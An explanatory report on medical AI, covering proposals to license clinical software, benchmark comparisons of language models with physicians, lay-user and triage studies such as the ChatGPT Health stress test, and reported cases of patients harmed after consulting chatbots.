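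Suspending software would also disrupt care for more patients than suspending a physician. When a state suspends a physician, her patients have to find another one. If it suspended software that renews prescriptions for 50,000 people, all of them would lose the service on the same day, and some would run out of tablets. A board might therefore hesitate to suspend it, even though a fault in the software could be affecting all 50,000. Any workable licence would need a plan for moving patients to clinicians quickly.

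Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the first proposal a "clever thought experiment" in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial that *JAMA Internal Medicine* published with it. They find a licence more flexible than device review, but expect that a central regulator would still have to test each model for potential harm before its release. They also doubt whether bodies like medical boards could acquire the necessary expertise in AI, and consider liability unresolved.

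Whether a licence would work as the researchers hope depends on who writes the rules. Bergman wants Congress to create a federal office, funded by developers' fees, to certify clinical AI. AI companies are also lobbying for a national licence, GRIP reports, because state-by-state approval slows them down. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills for state licensing of AI medical services. A national licence could require every company to pass a demanding test, or it could give a company with weak evidence access to all 50 states at once.

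### Questions that divide the three positions

Utah's officials and companies, the physicians' societies, and the researchers who would license software disagree partly about values, such as whether a patient is entitled to a human decision. Most of their dispute, though, turns on questions that evidence or law can help to answer:

- **Does a model know more than an individual clinician?** A licence would require proof of competence, but the examinations that clinicians sit may not provide it.
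- **Do patients benefit when they consult a model themselves?** Autonomous renewal relies heavily on what patients report and how they understand the questions.
- **How does treatment advice from models go wrong?** The board worries about outdated treatment that continues unnoticed, Bressman about invented facts and unstable answers.
- **Does a clinician's review make the advice safer?** The societies rely on it, yet the American College of Physicians itself warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking.
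- **Can limits on drugs and patients make renewals safe without that review?** Utah is betting that they can. The board does not believe that any renewal is routine enough.
- **Who may prescribe, and who answers for harm?** Washington's commission and Utah's officials have reached very different conclusions about what a state should allow.
- **What evidence would be enough, and who should judge it?** Utah's officials would decide from the pilot's own data, whereas Bressman wants common national standards. The societies have yet to make clear whether any result would persuade them.

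## Does a model know more than an individual clinician?

On written cases, a model usually knows more than an individual clinician. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur et al., *Science*, 30 April 2026) is the widest comparison. It compared o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, with earlier models and hundreds of clinicians. Newer models had overtaken o1-preview long before the paper appeared. OpenAI reported that o1, the finished version of o1-preview, scored 41.8% on a test of health conversations, and that GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 67.2%. The study is out of date as a measure of what models can do, but few others compare a model with so many physicians on so many kinds of task.

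### Five sets of written cases

The researchers first tested o1-preview on 143 diagnostic cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2021 and September 2024. Each case describes a real patient whose disease was hard to identify, and developers have tested diagnostic programs on the series since the 1950s. o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list of possibilities in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. On 70 of the cases, it gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

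o1-preview's training data may have included the published answers. To check, the researchers separated out the cases that the journal published after that data ended. The model solved 25 of these 34 cases (73.5%) and 87 of the 109 earlier ones (79.8%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Memorization probably does not explain most of the result, although 34 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. No physicians attempted the puzzles for this study, so this part shows that programs have improved, not that they outperform doctors.

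Physicians did take part in the next comparison, which used 20 simulated patients. Participants received information about each patient in four stages, from the first complaint to the test results, and explained their reasoning at each stage. Two physicians scored the explanations on a ten-point scale for documenting clinical reasoning. o1-preview earned full marks on 78 of 80 explanations. Attending physicians, who have finished their training, earned full marks on 28 of 80, and residents, who are still in training, on 16. The scale favors complete, orderly write-ups, which language models produce easily but busy physicians often skip.

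Another test on the same cases was more relevant to safety. Some diagnoses, such as a tear in the aorta when a patient has chest pain, are so dangerous that a physician must consider them even when they are unlikely. From the first complaint alone, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of these "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which was not significantly better than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. Only 18 cases contained such a diagnosis, so the comparison could have missed a real advantage, but it provides no evidence that the model was better at catching emergencies.

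The largest gap appeared in management plans. Twenty-five expert physicians helped develop the scoring rules and the five cases, which were based on real patients. In the published paper, the median score was 89% for o1-preview, 42% for GPT-4, and 34% for physicians using conventional resources such as web searches and reference works.

The Substack author allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that this gap "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority over physicians". Caution is warranted because the physicians supplied 199 answers, whereas o1-preview supplied five, one for each case. Awarding points item by item also favours whoever lists the most items, and a physician in an unpaid hour of research may stop once the main decision is clear. But length cannot fully explain the gap, because GPT-4 also writes at length and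 scored less than half as much as o1-preview.

Results on six other diagnostic cases were less decisive. Researchers have never released these cases publicly, so a model is unlikely to have seen them. o1-preview's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional resources. After adjusting for case difficulty, the researchers estimated an advantage of 20.2 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9, so the data are consistent with anything from no advantage to a very large one. GPT-4 had already scored 92%, which left little room for improvement.

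The last written experiment concerned probability. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a test detects 80 of them but also gives a false alarm in 90 of the 900 who are healthy. A patient who tests positive has a 47% chance of having the disease (80 out of 170), though many people would guess about 80%. In an earlier study, 553 practitioners (290 residents, 202 attending physicians and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants) had estimated the chance of disease in five primary care cases, before a test and after a positive or negative result. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview each of the same questions 100 times and compared all the estimates with ranges from the medical literature.

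o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4. It came clearly closer to the reference range than GPT-4 and the practitioners on only one topic, the stress test for coronary artery disease. The preprint nevertheless claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment", which overstates what its own figures show. The title in *Science* no longer includes the word "superhuman".

### Seventy-six patients in an emergency department

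Real hospital records are less tidy than written cases, so the researchers drew a random sample of patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period and were then admitted. They gave o1 and two attending internists the same text from each record at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after the emergency physician's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Each time, o1 and the internists separately listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and for more than 80% of the lists they could not tell whether the author was human.

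The model's lead over the physicians was widest at triage, when the record contained the least information. According to a summary of the *Science* paper by epocrates, a medical reference service, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 51 of 76 cases (67.1%), while the two physicians did so in 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%).

With 76 patients, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way. But the model and the physicians read the same records, so the comparison depends on the cases where one was right and the other wrong, and the totals don't show how many of those there were. If o1 was right about nine patients whom the better physician got wrong, and the reverse never happened, luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. If o1 alone was right about 20 patients and the physician alone about 11, luck would produce a gap of nine or more about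 one time in seven.

The gap also narrowed as information accumulated. By admission, o1 had identified the diagnosis in 63 of the preprint's 79 patients, compared with 60 and 54 for the two physicians. A lead of three patients over the better physician is too small to be strong evidence that o1 was more accurate.

The results suggest that o1 was at least as good as these two internists at naming the disease from an early record, and probably better. But two people are too few to represent the profession, and internists don't normally staff emergency departments. The hospital admitted every patient in the sample, so the results also don't show how well o1 would separate the seriously ill from those who could safely go home. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions are more often about urgency, immediate treatment and where to send the patient than about the exact diagnosis.

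### Which clinician does a model beat?

Whether a model is "better than a physician" can depend on whether it is compared with the average physician or the best one, a generalist or a specialist, or one reader or a panel, because clinicians differ so much from one another. On the five management cases, the middle half of the answers from physicians with conventional resources scored between 23% and 48%. GPT-4's median was 42%, above the physicians' median of 34%, but at least a quarter of the physicians' answers scored higher than GPT-4's median. It would be true to report that GPT-4 had beaten physicians, but a patient with one of the better physicians would still have been right to prefer her own doctor. o1-preview scored 89%, far above the physicians' range.

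Specialists also differ from one another, as the five Stanford specialists' scores in the MYCIN test showed. Graders also disagree. The two physicians who graded o1-preview's diagnoses for the *New England Journal* puzzles initially gave different scores in 23 of 143 cases, even though they had the published answers.

Because clinicians' performance varies widely, a model that performs consistently can beat many of them without matching the best clinician for a given case. Suppose that five physicians each practise a different specialty, and that a test contains 20 cases from each field. Each physician solves 18 of the 20 cases in her own field and 48 of the other 80, for a total of 66. A model that solves 15 cases in every field scores 75, more than any of the physicians. But the specialist in each field solves 18 cases to the model's 15, so a hospital that sent every patient to the right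 specialist would solve 90.

Patients do not always reach the right specialist, and physicians often face questions outside their own field, as the OpenEvidence logs showed. A model that knows many fields about equally well is most useful to those physicians, and to patients who would otherwise see a generalist or nobody. It is less useful to someone who already has a good specialist.

A panel sets an even higher standard, because a model that outperforms each of two doctors may not outperform them together. In the Boston sample, the better physician missed 34 of the 76 diagnoses at triage. If the other physician had listed nine of those 34, the pair would have matched the model's 51. This comparison somewhat favours the physicians, who could list ten diagnoses per case between them while the model could list only five, but it is still relevant because hospitals use second opinions for difficult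 cases.

### Scores against criteria that physicians wrote

Most of these experiments used few cases. The best-known larger tests come from OpenAI, which also sells some of the models they measure. One of them, HealthBench (2025), contains 5,000 health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper that introduces a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. A language model checks each answer against the criteria. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that this grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. It also reported that in OpenAI's early tests, answers that doctors wrote unaided scored lowest.

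Doctors rarely write long replies to strangers in a chat window, so that result may have reflected the format as much as their knowledge. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *HealthBench Professional*. They selected 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates. The tasks are ones that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work, and they cover questions about patients' care, medical writing and research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the grading criteria for each task. The baseline answers came from physicians in the matching specialty, who had web access and no time limit.

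Answers gain and lose points according to a set of criteria. For example, a physician might ask what to do about a patient on lisinopril whose potassium has risen to a worrying level. The criteria might give eight points for repeating the blood test promptly, seven for stopping or reducing the drug, and five for asking about potassium supplements and ibuprofen, with ten points off for raising the dose. An answer that includes the first two recommendations earns 15 of the 20 available points, or 75%. If it also suggests raising the dose, its score falls to 25%. The benchmark deducts further points from answers longer than 2,000 characters, so that a model gains less by listing everything that might be relevant.

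Physicians scored 43.7 on this scale in April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which adds tools for medical work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, about the same as the physicians, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored well below them at 36.1. Models have improved since then. Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI products, lists 63.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for the newer Claude Fable 5.1.

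The physicians were specialists with unlimited time, and they scored low partly because each answered alone but was graded on criteria from several physicians. Each lost points for leaving out anything the others considered important, so the score does not mean that more than half their advice was wrong. GPT-6 Astra's 63.4 is not an accuracy rate either. Hicks and colleagues chose tasks that were difficult for OpenAI's recent models, and in about a third of them physicians were trying to make a model fail. Everyday questions should be easier for the models, so the results probably understate their lead over physicians.

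Other features of the test may exaggerate that lead. The grader is an OpenAI model, and it could give higher scores to answers written the way a model writes. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) show in *MDIA* how much the testing method matters. Their medical system, a product of the company TietAI, scored 62.7 with OpenAI's grader and 65.9 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 525 tasks, 115 contain a follow-up question, and an earlier version of their system scored five or six points higher when it was given the whole conversation instead of just the last message. A three-point difference between two leading models therefore means little, but the gap of nearly 20 points between GPT-6 Astra and the physicians is too large to dismiss in this way.

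Older tests of medical knowledge have become too easy to separate good models from each other. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) compared eight models of very different strength on eight medical benchmarks. On three knowledge tests, one based on official board examinations for physicians, the top three models all scored at least 85%. On the original HealthBench, the eight models' scores had a standard deviation of at most four points. The collaboration dropped these four tests from its ranking and kept HealthBench Professional.

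Its results for 22 current models show that their knowledge is uneven. Among the ten highest-ranked, the median score on HealthBench Professional was 69.1 for communicating with patients, 55.5 for clinical decisions and 47.0 for medical calculations. In a separate breakdown by five kinds of work, planning and carrying out treatment had the lowest median, at 53.0, compared with 59.1 for assessment and diagnosis. Testing only diagnosis would therefore overstate the ability of a model meant to prescribe.

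The choice of model also matters more in some fields than in others. In psychiatry, GPT-6 Astra scored 70.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored 23.0, while the ten models' scores for medical understanding all fell between 47.6 and 64.6. A regulator approving a psychiatric renewal service would need to know which model it runs on, because some products would outperform physicians and others would fall far short of them.

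### Knowledge that starts from someone else's findings

In nearly all of these tests, the model receives facts that someone has already collected by interviewing the patient, feeling the abdomen, ordering the blood test and deciding what to write down. Even at triage in Boston, o1 worked from a nurse's note, the patient's vital signs and a presumptive diagnosis. The models beat physicians at interpreting findings that people had gathered, which is a large part of medicine but leaves out much of the bedside work. A commentary that *Science* published with the study, quoted by allenlimd, warns that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor". EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* notes that imaging and bedside assessment remain difficult for current systems.

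A model can make up for some missing facts by asking for them, but current models are weakest at this. *InclusionMed* sorted the criteria of HealthBench Professional into eight types. The top ten models had their lowest median pass rate, 66.1%, on criteria about gathering and clarifying information, and seven of the ten did worse on these than on any other type. A model may know that lisinopril is dangerous in pregnancy and still fail to ask a 41-year-old woman whether she could be pregnant before renewing her prescription.

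Acting on a decision is another separate skill. In PhysicianBench, another test in the collaboration's ranking, a model must find information in a simulated health record, take the necessary actions and document them. A case counts as a success only if every checkpoint is correct. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, completing 62 of 100 cases. Among the top ten models, the median failure rate was 4.9% for retrieving data, 12.8% for clinical reasoning and 17.4% for carrying out actions such as entering an order. A model can therefore choose the right treatment and then enter the wrong order. These rates do not show that models are worse than people at the work, because the collaboration gives no physicians' score for the same cases, and busy physicians make mistakes in records too.

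## Do patients benefit when they consult a model themselves?

A patient who consults a model has to supply the medical details herself and then decide what to do with the answer. Tests on written cases skip both steps. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) is the largest trial to include them. People who consulted a model were no better at choosing where to seek care than people who used a search engine or their own judgement, and they were worse at working out what was wrong.

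### What 1,298 people did with three models

The researchers worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine a scenario happening to them at home. Each person had to say what the illness might be and choose what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source and mostly used Google. They also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models.

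| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

The scores for each model come from *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* in The Decoder, and the control group's scores come from *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* in heise online. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) that the control group's lead in naming conditions was statistically meaningful.

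The models' advice on urgency was mediocre. Even a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would have chosen the right action only 56% of the time on average. Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham, who studies how patients use AI, offered an explanation in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. Models are trained mainly on textbooks and case reports, she said, and much less on the open-ended decision-making that doctors learn through experience.

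According to heise online, the transcripts show that the models named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of cases when people typed to them, compared with 95% when the models were given the full scenario. The models therefore lost roughly a quarter of the right answers because they received less information, or received it piecemeal. Users then named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, so at least 30 more percentage points were lost after a right answer had appeared on the screen.

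One participant with gallstones told the model about severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion. Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The Decoder reports that the models suggested 2.2 conditions on average and users adopted 1.33, of which only about a third were correct. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* adds that replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart.

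In another pair of conversations, about the bleed on the brain, both participants told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. One called the headache "terrible", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. The other had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o sent that person to the emergency room. Andrew Bean, the lead author, told the New York Times that very small words made very big differences. But "suddenly" is an important clinical fact, because a headache that peaks at once is the classic warning of such a bleed. The first participant left this out, and GPT-4o didn't ask how the pain began, as a physician would have. A physician would have worried even without that fact, because a stiff neck with sensitivity to light can mean meningitis.

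The Star reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from users. *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*, in The Express Tribune, reports that the team studied only around 30 conversations in detail, so that share is rough. Bean wants chatbots to ask follow-up questions, as doctors do, and does not think patients should have to learn to write better questions.

The trial has limits. Participants were acting from a script, whereas someone with gallstones can feel where it hurts. Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise online that the scores for models "alone" are somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote those queries. The models date from 2024, none was a reasoning model, and participants used them without the hidden instructions that a product such as ChatGPT adds. OpenAI says that it has retired the version in the trial, and that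 current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More questions should reduce how much relevant information users leave out, but they may do little for a user who cannot choose between two plausible diagnoses.

Higher test scores cannot show whether newer models have closed the gap, so another trial with people is needed. Bean and colleagues compared models' scores on medical exam questions with users' scores, and found that model scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to user scores below 20%. Simulated patients, played by other language models, did not predict the failures either. One registered trial, NCT07250516, which Syfrah lists, randomises lay people to the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine and compares their decisions with their own first guesses. This design would show whether consulting a model improves on people's first guesses and whether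 it helps more than a search engine.

### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They ran each of the 60 versions in 16 variations, changing the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether a problem such as lack of insurance or transport made care hard to reach. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency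 department now.

Half of the vignettes had a single correct level. On these, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale: it was correct 93% of the time for cases that could wait weeks and 77% of the time for those that needed a doctor within two days. It did badly at both ends. It told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none to an emergency department, and in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

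That last figure, which made the headlines, rests on only 64 responses to four vignettes about two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In its explanations, ChatGPT Health mentioned that carbon dioxide was rising in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but cited his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and all 128 responses were right. Including those would lower the under-triage rate to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies a tester picks. Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's authors, made a similar distinction when he told OPB, for *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), that the trouble came in cases with an "element of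 time".

The journal's reviewers had raised this before publication. In the *Peer Review File*, one pointed out that only four of the 30 clear vignettes were emergencies, and objected that the 16 variations hardly changed the answers, so the researchers had not really tested the system 960 times. Another doubted that people in an emergency would open a chatbot instead of calling an ambulance. Reviewers also found the prompts unlike anything a patient would type, and one wanted the system to answer in its own words. Ramaswamy and colleagues added the textbook cases, relabelled the study a stress test and acknowledged the forced choice as a limitation. They maintained that real users, who leave out details, would probably fare no better.

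OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower similarly told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also said that people are meant to ask follow-up questions and add context, according to Advisory Board (2026).

The most thorough re-analysis, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), supports part of that complaint. It tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 vignettes. With the original prompt, 8 of the 48 responses (17%) to the four emergency vignettes under-triaged the case, all of them for asthma described without measurements. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models reply freely, under-triage rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's words but required a single-letter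 answer, it fell to 21%.

The free-text replies explain much of the difference in results. For the diabetic patient without blood results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones now, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The four-level scale has no option between "24 to 48 hours" and "now", so the graders marked this advice as under-triage. A physician who audited a sample considered such advice safe. The physician also disagreed that the asthma case required an emergency department, although Ramaswamy and colleagues had written that "no experienced clinician would delay" the cases missed in their study.

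However, this does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it, because OpenAI did not offer it in their region, and only one physician did the audit. The models also generated new answers for each format, so the advice itself may have differed, not just how hard it was to score. An earlier version of their paper concluded that natural conversation improves triage, but they withdrew that as a general claim after a fuller experiment. The 52% should not be read as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. But in 28 of 32 responses, ChatGPT Health told a man whose rescue inhaler had failed four times that he could wait a day or two, and a patient who followed that advice could die.

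The format also does not explain the study's findings on suicide. ChatGPT Health can show a banner linking to a crisis line. One scenario described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the prompt also included normal laboratory results, which do not help predict whether someone will take an overdose. Across seven such scenarios, each in two versions, the banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes.

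Users cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to spot such errors. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated emergencies as less urgent than they were in 23 responses. They reported "high" confidence in all 23, as they did in nearly all their other responses.

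### One hundred patients in Boston

The most encouraging results come from real patients under close supervision. Google built the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) on its Gemini models to interview patients by text. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026) reports a 2025 test at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history, summarised it so that the patient could correct mistakes, and then suggested diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The clinician received the transcript and a summary.

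A supervising physician watched every chat live through a shared screen. The supervisor had to stop the chat if anyone seemed at risk of harm, if it caused serious distress, if AMIE's output could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked. No supervisor had to stop a chat, but supervisors stepped in with a remark three times: to rule out a possible emergency, to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as still to come. After each chat, the supervisor also talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

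Two patients missed their appointments. For the other 98, three physicians reviewed the records eight weeks later to establish a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis in 88 cases (90%), among the first three in 73 and in first place in 55. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians', and found no significant difference in the safety or appropriateness of the management plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had more information, because they had seen the patient as well as the record.

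The 90% may be slightly too high. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, and the record often contained only the judgement of a clinician who might have read AMIE's suggestions first. In more than half of the surveys from clinicians who had read the transcript, the clinician thought that reading it had definitely or probably changed what they did. If AMIE's list influenced the clinician's diagnosis, the two would agree more often than if the clinician had made the diagnosis independently.

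The patients were also a selected group. The study excluded:

- anyone whom clinic staff had judged to need emergency care;
- patients known to be pregnant, and anyone with a mental health complaint;
- people with more than one main complaint;
- under-18s, people new to the practice and those whose record did not give English as their main language;
- people who did not use the clinic's online portal or had only a phone to chat on.

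This screening mostly worked, but two patients turned out during the chat to have concerns the study excluded, one about pregnancy and one about mental health. They had booked for a different reason from the one they wanted to discuss. Of the 114 people who started, 100 finished, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that talking to AMIE made anyone healthier. Clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful in three-quarters of their surveys, and those interviewed said that patients arrived better prepared and that more of the visit was left for discussing treatment. Neither patients nor clinicians saw AMIE's management plans, so the study offers no evidence about what happens when a patient follows a model's treatment advice.

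### Why the results differ

The three studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they tested different arrangements.

| | Bean and colleagues | Ramaswamy and colleagues | Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who described the illness | Lay people acting out a scenario | Physicians, in writing | Patients with a real complaint |
| Who led the questioning | The user | Nobody, since the prompt required an immediate answer | The model |
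| Were emergencies included? | Yes | Yes | No, clinic staff had screened them out |
| What came next | The user decided alone | The model's answer was final | A physician's debrief, then a visit |

AMIE keeps a running list of missing information and asks about it, so it would probably have asked a patient with gallstones where the pain was. The participants in the British trial had to guess which details mattered. This may be the most important difference for product developers, because they can change who leads the conversation without waiting for a more knowledgeable model.

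Screening matters more for safety. A system that missed every case of diabetic ketoacidosis could still have finished the Boston study without a single safety stop, because staff had already sent those patients elsewhere. Someone who opens a chatbot on their own has not been screened by clinic staff. The absence of safety stops is therefore mainly evidence about patients who were already unlikely to be in immediate danger, and 100 patients are too few to reveal rare errors.

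A list of seven possibilities that includes the right one is much more useful before a visit, where a clinician can examine the patient and order a test, than to someone using the model alone. AMIE's first suggestion was right in only 56% of cases, and the British participants could not choose reliably from lists of two or three.

### Whether models ask for what is missing

General models are inconsistent at questioning patients. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let six of them answer freely, 37% of the replies included at least one direct question to the patient. The figure was 52% for Gemini 3 Flash and 17% for Claude Opus 4.6. More often, the models gave conditional advice, such as going to hospital if a reading was high. This is sensible if the patient can take the reading and will act on it. The researchers never let a patient reply, so we don't know how these conversations would have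 ended. They consider a test with scripted replies the most important missing experiment in the field.

Models also tend to answer before requesting enough information. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases in three rounds. The models had to request each piece of information individually before committing to a diagnosis and treatment. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%. On average, the models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which contained the genetic results that should guide treatment. Several models requested one or two items and then answered.

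The models that gathered more information were also more accurate, with a strong correlation of 0.69. This does not prove that asking more would improve a given model, since a more capable one might both ask more and reason better. The models' explanations did little to reveal the problem. Of the written reasoning that the researchers could grade, 91% met a standard for high-quality clinical reasoning, but the models' average score on the cases was 56%. The models worked on specialist cases and requested information from a record rather than talking with patients, but the results fit the weakness at gathering information that *InclusionMed* found in newer models.

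Google has tested the value of structured questioning more directly. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) randomised users of Google's health app to either a structured agent that prepares them for an appointment or a chatbot with minimal instructions. This comparison can show whether the design of the conversation matters, but not whether either kind of AI is better than none, because every group used AI.

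Prescription renewals also depend on what patients tell the software. Even if the software asks the woman renewing her lisinopril what other medicines she takes, she may leave out the ibuprofen for her back because she buys it without a prescription. Taking the two drugs together can harm her kidneys. The British trial is a good reason to test such questions on ordinary patients before relying on their answers.

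### Harm outside the laboratory

Physicians have published a few cases of patients harmed after consulting a chatbot. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he used sodium bromide, which is toxic over time, in place of table salt for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks there before he recovered. The physicians never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide but no question about why they wanted to know.

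An earlier case resembles the missed emergencies in the triage test. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who had double vision after a heart procedure. He relied on ChatGPT's assessment of his symptoms and so delayed treatment for a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that is often a warning of a stroke.

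Both patients used early versions of ChatGPT, and two cases cannot show how often such harm happens. People also come to harm after reading websites, and doctors rarely write case reports about patients whom a chatbot persuaded to call an ambulance. Science News reports that ECRI, a patient safety organisation, ranked medical use of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, but the ranking does not measure how many people were injured.

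Sumant Ranji, a physician who directs a centre for diagnostic research at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks the evidence already justifies a warning. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he advises patients not to use public models for diagnosis or triage at present. The British trial supports him on diagnosis, at least for models of that generation. But people who used Google chose the right action no more often than those who used a chatbot, so giving up the chatbot for triage would mainly help patients who could call a nurse or doctor instead.

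## How treatment advice from models goes wrong

A model can have the right rule for a drug and still give dangerous advice because it lacks the fact about the patient that the rule depends on. For example, a 67-year-old man has taken metformin, a common tablet for type 2 diabetes, for six years. Healthy kidneys clear the drug, but if they fail, it can accumulate and contribute to a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Doctors track kidney function with the eGFR, an estimate from a blood test of how fast the kidneys filter. Salix's *HIGHLIGHTS OF PRESCRIBING INFORMATION*, the label for one brand of metformin, rules out the drug for anyone whose eGFR is below 30.

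A man taking metformin asks a chatbot whether to continue. He feels well and reports that his last kidney test, ten months ago, showed an eGFR of 52. A hospital tested him again three weeks ago while treating a chest infection, and the result was 27. Nobody told him, so he can't mention it in the chat. The model applies the right rule to the old result and advises him to continue. The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin, recommends an eGFR test before treatment and at least once a year afterwards, so even a model that required a result from the past year would accept the old one. His pharmacy's record of the metformin wouldn't include either test result.

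A model with access to the hospital's records could look up the new result, and one without access could still ask whether he has been in hospital or had a blood test since. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches, which suggests that models often fail to notice such gaps. When the researchers cut the patient's history to a fifth of the full information, the share of cases in which a model recognised that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. The study concerned diagnosis, but a model that made the same mistake here would leave the man on metformin.

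### What specialists found in 100 consultations

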